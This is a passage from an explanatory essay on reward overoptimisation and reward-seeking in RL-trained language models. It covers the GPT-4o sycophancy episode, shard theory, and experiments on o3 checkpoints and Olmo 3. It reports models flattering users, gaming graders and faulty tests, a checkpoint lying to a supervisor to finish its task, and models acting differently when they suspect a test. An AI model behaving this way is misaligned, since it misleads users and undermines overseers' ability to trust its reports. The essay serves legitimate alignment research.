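Choosing from more answers helps at first because good answers are much more common than exploits. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is an exploit, and if so, an exploit will almost certainly have the highest score. Reinforcement learning does something similar by repeatedly making high-scoring answers more likely. So a reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be a poor guide for intensive training.

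In a recent example of overoptimisation, Rahman and colleagues' mathematics model learned to append an extra problem to its answers. Checking whether the answers were correct revealed the failure, but overoptimisation is harder to notice when the only measure of quality is whether people like the answers.

### When users reward agreement

Sycophancy is a tendency to please people at the expense of being accurate or helpful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

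OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers.

The ratings were one of several changes, which also involved memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

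Suppose a frank answer gets 1.0 from the main signal and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.9 from user ratings.

| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0.91 | 0.815 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.83 |

If two changes each shift 15% of the weight towards what users like, the frank answer still ranks first after either change alone, but the flattering answer ranks first after both. Testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

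OpenAI's tests before release also missed the sycophancy. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured it. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the model had been trained on. If people reward flattery during training, they are likely to approve of it in a test too.

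In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The problem with short-term feedback also limits the remedy that works for TAMER, which is to maximise immediate human reward. That remedy is reasonable if the trainer has already considered the consequences of each action, but a user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may not yet know whether the advice was good.

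OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the user ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than the other changes. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releasing models and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release, even when user trials look good.

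## Does the pattern of reward decide what an agent cares about?

A model that flatters its users after training on their ratings may be seeking approval, or it may just flatter out of habit. Nobody can tell which until the model meets a user who clearly dislikes flattery. A model seeking approval will then become blunt, while one acting out of habit will keep flattering. In this sense, an agent cares about whatever its behaviour follows when things that used to occur together no longer do. Its value estimates don't reveal this, as we saw with the corridor agent.

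### Reward as a cause of motives

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents do not want reward by default. In a policy gradient update, reward only sets the size and sign of the change to the agent's parameters, and the agent need not observe the reward or have any concept of it. Turner concluded that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and that these are usually about things in the agent's surroundings.

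Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that led to the reward recognised rubbish and steered the robot towards the bin. None of them concerned the button, so the reward did not strengthen any interest in it. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it will decide whether to press it using the motives it already has. Those motives favour putting rubbish in the bin, which pressing the button doesn't do.

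Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, extends this idea to how people, and perhaps AI systems, acquire values. A shard is a group of computations that becomes active in certain situations because earlier rewards in similar situations strengthened it. For example, a baby who tastes juice gets a reward from the sugar, which strengthens the tendency to reach for juice when a glass is in view. As the child learns to plan, further rewards strengthen plans for getting juice from another room. The child ends up with a motive to get juice, alongside others concerning people, toys and so on, and the situation determines which has the most influence.

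If this is right, the pattern of reward matters a great deal, but its effect depends on how the learning algorithm assigns credit. Eligibility traces give the most credit to the latest steps, so a late reward can strengthen a motive that played no part in producing it. GRPO strengthens a pointless aside as much as a useful calculation in the same correct answer. It also stops strengthening a motive that succeeds every time.

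Some trained agents pursue things that merely accompanied reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead of pursuing either the coin or the reward.

The best objection is that reward would also strengthen thinking about reward, if that thinking helped the agent get more of it. The rubbish robot had no such thoughts, but a language model has learned about reinforcement learning from its earlier training data. Turner's argument allows for this, since it concerns what happens by default. It implies that a model must already think about its grader in some attempts before training can make it do so more often. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motives in general,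 which the reward function can evaluate only if they come up during the model's exploration. Whether an agent comes to seek reward therefore depends partly on what the model is like when reinforcement learning starts.

### The case that training favours reward-seekers

Other researchers, including Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023, have argued that training could produce models that aim at reward itself, or at whatever produces it. They assume that training makes higher-reward policies more common, that the reward sometimes differs from what the developers want, and that the model understands its situation well enough to notice the difference.

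Suppose automatic tests grade a model on 100 programming tasks, and the tests for five of them contain mistakes. A model that does exactly what the user asked on every task passes 95, while one that works out what the tests check can pass all 100. If half the attempts at a task with faulty tests satisfy the tests and the other half satisfy the user, GRPO gives the first half an advantage of +1 and the second half −1.

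However, a model can pass the faulty tests without thinking about reward. It might have learned separate tricks for different kinds of task, or want to make tests pass. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that fit training equally well, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. It also suggests that developers can make intended motives nearly as successful in training. One method is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that a model that exploits them can still be following instructions.

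The usual reply is that reward-seeking is more general than a collection of tricks. A model that works out what each grader rewards can use the same strategy in every task, including new ones. Correcting the five faulty tests after the model has learned this strategy would not remove it, because a reward-seeker would also pass the corrected tests.

A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the*, a later essay by Turner, takes a middle position. The commenter argues that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 probably would not tamper with its own reward signal if it could. They think o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding situations, and that this probably does not extend to other situations. On this view, the evidence counts against models being pure reward-seekers, but training could still produce models that partly seek whatever makes training favour them.

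### Setting the grader against the developer

A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers want behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the two apart by changing what models believed about their graders.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of these documents. The documents described what the grader and users preferred but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both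 copies then did the same programming tasks.

The gap between the copies shows whose preference the model follows:

gap = logit(rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them) − logit(rate if users prefer them)

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure useful when a rate is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move.

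Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested when the prompt states the grader's preference. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote code in the style users preferred.

The documents also had to describe two parties with opposed preferences. In early experiments, they described only one party, and models guessed what the others would want. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leaders must support the law, and began writing comprehensions. OpenAI adds on its alignment blog that documents about comprehensions might also make models use them just by mentioning them. When the documents describe two opposed preferences, both copies read about both styles, so neither guesses about unstated preferences nor mere exposure to a style can easily account for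 a consistent gap in the grader's favour.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the party each version was trained to please.

### What changed during o3's training

They then tested checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

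In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, while the other had read the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the gap between the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
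|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so reading that the grader favoured completion made little difference. Reading that the grader favoured honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because all the documents mention honesty often. Since both copies read about honesty, the difference between their rates is more reliable evidence than either rate alone.

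The later checkpoint might have learned the documents better, which would enlarge any preference it already had. The results for programming style make this explanation less likely. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and other parties tended to grow during training, while the gaps among those other parties changed comparatively little. The size of the trend varied across sets.

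The models' written reasoning would have been a poor guide to the change between the two checkpoints. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but the promise test showed a much larger change.

Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to graders. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit tests, and found that it shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. They had not trained this version themselves, so the test was also an independent check on the method.

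These results show that a model can come to depend on its beliefs about what earns reward, which is hard to explain if training strengthened only task-related habits. But they don't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. It might have sought reward for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals, and the measure is designed to count both cases. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to the kind of task they tested. A motive to please the grader that is active mainly in coding would fit shard theory quite well.

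How worrying this is depends on how far ahead such a model looks. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a common first reaction to o3's reasoning was that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore less concerning. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode has no reason to give up any of that reward to gain influence later. It could still lie to a supervisor to complete the current task, as the late checkpoint did.

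### A replication that found no effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, so outsiders can make a similar comparison. The attempt did not reproduce the effect.

This is evidence against the idea that verifiable rewards always make a model seek reward. It is weaker evidence against the o3 result, because the two models' training differed in several ways. OpenAI's checkpoints came from a run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Olmo 3 was trained on comparisons between answers before reinforcement learning, and this could have strengthened other motives. The models may also have differed in how long they trained and in how much their tasks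 rewarded attention to the grader.

Another possibility is that the documents worked less well on Olmo. The method works only if the model has a clear concept of its grader and can connect new facts to it. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to have clearer concepts. A model that cannot apply what it read in the documents would show no gap, regardless of what it cared about.

Reinforcement learning does seem to affect Olmo's awareness of tests. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions with 32 billion parameters, one of which had about three more weeks of training on verifiable rewards. The longer-trained version mentioned about twice as often that it might be in a test. But vigji's result suggests that Olmo may have learned to notice tests without learning to try to please whoever grades them.

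### How a motive's head start affects training

Toy models help explain why similar training might make one model seek reward and not another. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers a softmax policy, which assigns each strategy i a probability πᵢ based on a parameter θᵢ. On average, each update changes the parameter by an amount proportional to

πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the strategy's reward and r̄ is the average reward of the whole policy. The factor πᵢ appears because the model learns more about strategies it uses more often. The factor in brackets is the strategy's advantage.

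Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts because it wants to help the user and in 10% because it wants a high score, and fails in the other 70%. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so the average reward is 0.3. Both motives have an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, but the first update raises the parameter for helping by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 units and the parameter for scoring by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

| | Wants to help | Wants a high score | Fails |
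|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| When failures reach 1% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1% |

Wanting to help the user and wanting a high score earned the same reward, yet the ratio of the first to the second grew from 2 to about 14. If the starting ratio had been reversed, wanting a high score would have ended up ahead by the same margin. Behaviour during training would have been identical in both cases, so an evaluation that measured only success could not show which motive had spread. The two models would behave differently only in situations where helping the user does not earn a high score.

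Chance can also determine which motive prevails. Real training uses a limited number of attempts, so even if two motives start equal, one will usually appear more often in the first few groups. Training then reinforces that motive, and it appears more often still. Geodesic found that smaller groups and larger steps made final outcomes vary more between runs.

A motive that starts out dominant can eventually be displaced if another earns more reward. Geodesic also considers a model that can solve only 80% of its tasks properly but can cheat on all of them. If cheating starts out rare, the model first learns to solve tasks properly. Once nearly all its attempts are honest, the average reward is about 0.8, so honest attempts have an advantage close to zero and cheating has an advantage of about 0.2. Cheating then takes over if training continues long enough. A good starting point makes a lasting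 difference in this setup only if the rewards are equal or training stops in time.

### How quickly does a behaviour spread?

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a related idea on real training runs. It borrows from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour will become from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it. The prediction uses the behaviour's log-odds, L = logit(p), where p is the share of answers that show it. The simplest equation of this type gives the change in each batch of training as

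ΔL = κη × g

Here g is how far the behaviour's average reward exceeds the alternatives' average, measured in standard deviations of reward within a group of answers. The product κη is a constant that reflects how fast a particular training recipe learns.

For example, if κη = 0.02 and g = 0.5, L rises by 0.01 per batch. A behaviour that starts in 1% of answers then needs about 460 batches to reach 50%, because its log-odds start at about −4.6. One that starts in 10% of answers needs about 220. If g were −0.5, both behaviours would become rarer.

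The report fitted κη to one run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The same constant predicted whether different reward functions would make a misbehaviour more or less common. This supports the idea that both the starting model and the reward matter. However, these results concern observable behaviour, and two motives that produce the same answers would have the same g.

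Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait can be any tendency whose frequency may change during training, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare and test explanations they usually give only in words. The researchers, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it on several training pipelines and models. They want to find which pressures make harmful traits spread, so developers can change those pressures directly.

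### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Trait Selection Decomposition predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a developer trains an agent for 1,000 updates. With one environment, all 1,000 can reinforce a trick that works only there. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, only 10 can reinforce each environment's trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. Variety therefore favours the general strategy, even though the developer has not increased the amount of training or changed how often any given behaviour earns reward.

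An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion. In each environment, the expected reward is

R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Training can raise all three. If the three quantities follow sigmoid curves, as they do in the toy model, the pressure to reason about reward more often is proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l), and the pressure to improve the local skill is proportional to (1 − p)·l(1 − l).

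Suppose p = 1%, s = 0.6 and l = 0.3. Reasoning about reward works twice as well as the local skill, but the model rarely tries it. The pressure towards reasoning about reward is therefore about 0.003, compared with 0.21 for the local skill. If both are equally easy to learn, the local skill will work as well as reasoning about reward before the model starts reasoning about reward noticeably more often.

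Now suppose there are 100 such environments. Reward-seeking and skill at it transfer fully between them, while local skills do not transfer at all. The pressure towards reward-seeking adds up to about 0.3, which is more than the pressure on each local skill. As reward-seeking becomes more common, the model also gets better at it, and it soon becomes the main strategy. *Physics of RL* finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to become the main strategy. This relationship is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

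The toy model assumes that training continues until nothing changes, so adding environments also adds training. The prediction from Trait Selection Decomposition is more specific because it holds computation constant. *Physics of RL* also assumes that reasoning about reward has an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as other skills. If developers gave the agent accurate tests and clear instructions, reasoning about the grader might have no initial advantage.

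Variety could also help spread motives that developers want. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader reinforcement learning run. The model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction, and did better on evaluations of deception and reward hacking. The effect appeared in tasks and grading methods outside the training data, even when the training on beneficial traits covered only one domain. This is evidence against a version of shard theory in which motives stay tied to the situations that produced them. It also shows that dispositions other than reward-seeking can transfer between tasks.

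### What depends on frequency, timing or source?

None of these experiments varied how often or when reward arrived and then measured what the model cared about. The table lists what each one varied.

| Work | What varied | Aspect of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues on o3 | Amount of training, beliefs about the grader | Source, but only through beliefs |
| vigji on Olmo 3 | Training on verifiable rewards, beliefs about the grader | Source, but only through beliefs |
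| Geodesic | Starting motives, average reward for each strategy | Frequency, in part |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Starting behaviour, reward functions | Frequency, in part |
| *Physics of RL* | Number of environments | None |
| Trait Selection Decomposition's prediction | Variety at fixed computation | None |

In the toy models, the frequency of reward matters because it can change how much better one motive does than another. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and a rare behaviour raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. If other answers succeed half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 and g is 0.2. If they succeed 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and g is about 1. The same improvement therefore gives the behaviour about five times the selective advantage when success is rare, although groups that contain only failures would offset some of this increase. Giving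 every answer an extra reward of 1 would make reward more frequent but leave g unchanged.

A commenter on Turner's later essay suggests another way that frequency might matter, asking how much of o3's drive to solve tasks comes from coding rewards being closer to pass or fail. If an honest account of a failure earns no reward, completing the task is the only thing worth pursuing. Using the contrastive method to compare models trained with and without partial credit would test this directly.

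The order of training could matter, as well as delays in reward. *optimisation over non stationary distributions creates* considers what happens when developers alternate between objectives. If a model can easily tell the objectives apart, it can keep a separate strategy for each. If it can't, or if it has to use the same internal machinery for both, each phase of training may undo part of what the previous phase taught. A commenter in the accompanying discussion expects longer phases to cause more turnover in strategies. The proposal still needs to be tested in experiments.

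The clearest link between the source of reward and motives is that models can tell sources apart. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) points to evidence that models that seek high scores tend to follow automatic graders to the letter, without working out what the task is for, but do this less when they believe a person is judging them. One would expect this if rewards from automatic graders strengthened a motive that the presence of such a grader triggers.

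If so, making the model worse at telling automatic graders from people could backfire. Some researchers have proposed removing information about graders from training data to make reward-seeking less likely. Puria worries that literal compliance would still earn high reward but would no longer depend on recognising an automatic grader, so the model might start complying literally with people too. Puria does not think this is the most likely outcome, but it follows from the same reasoning as the rubbish robot example, because reward would strengthen whatever the model was responding to at the time, and a model with no concept of a grader would have to be responding to something else.
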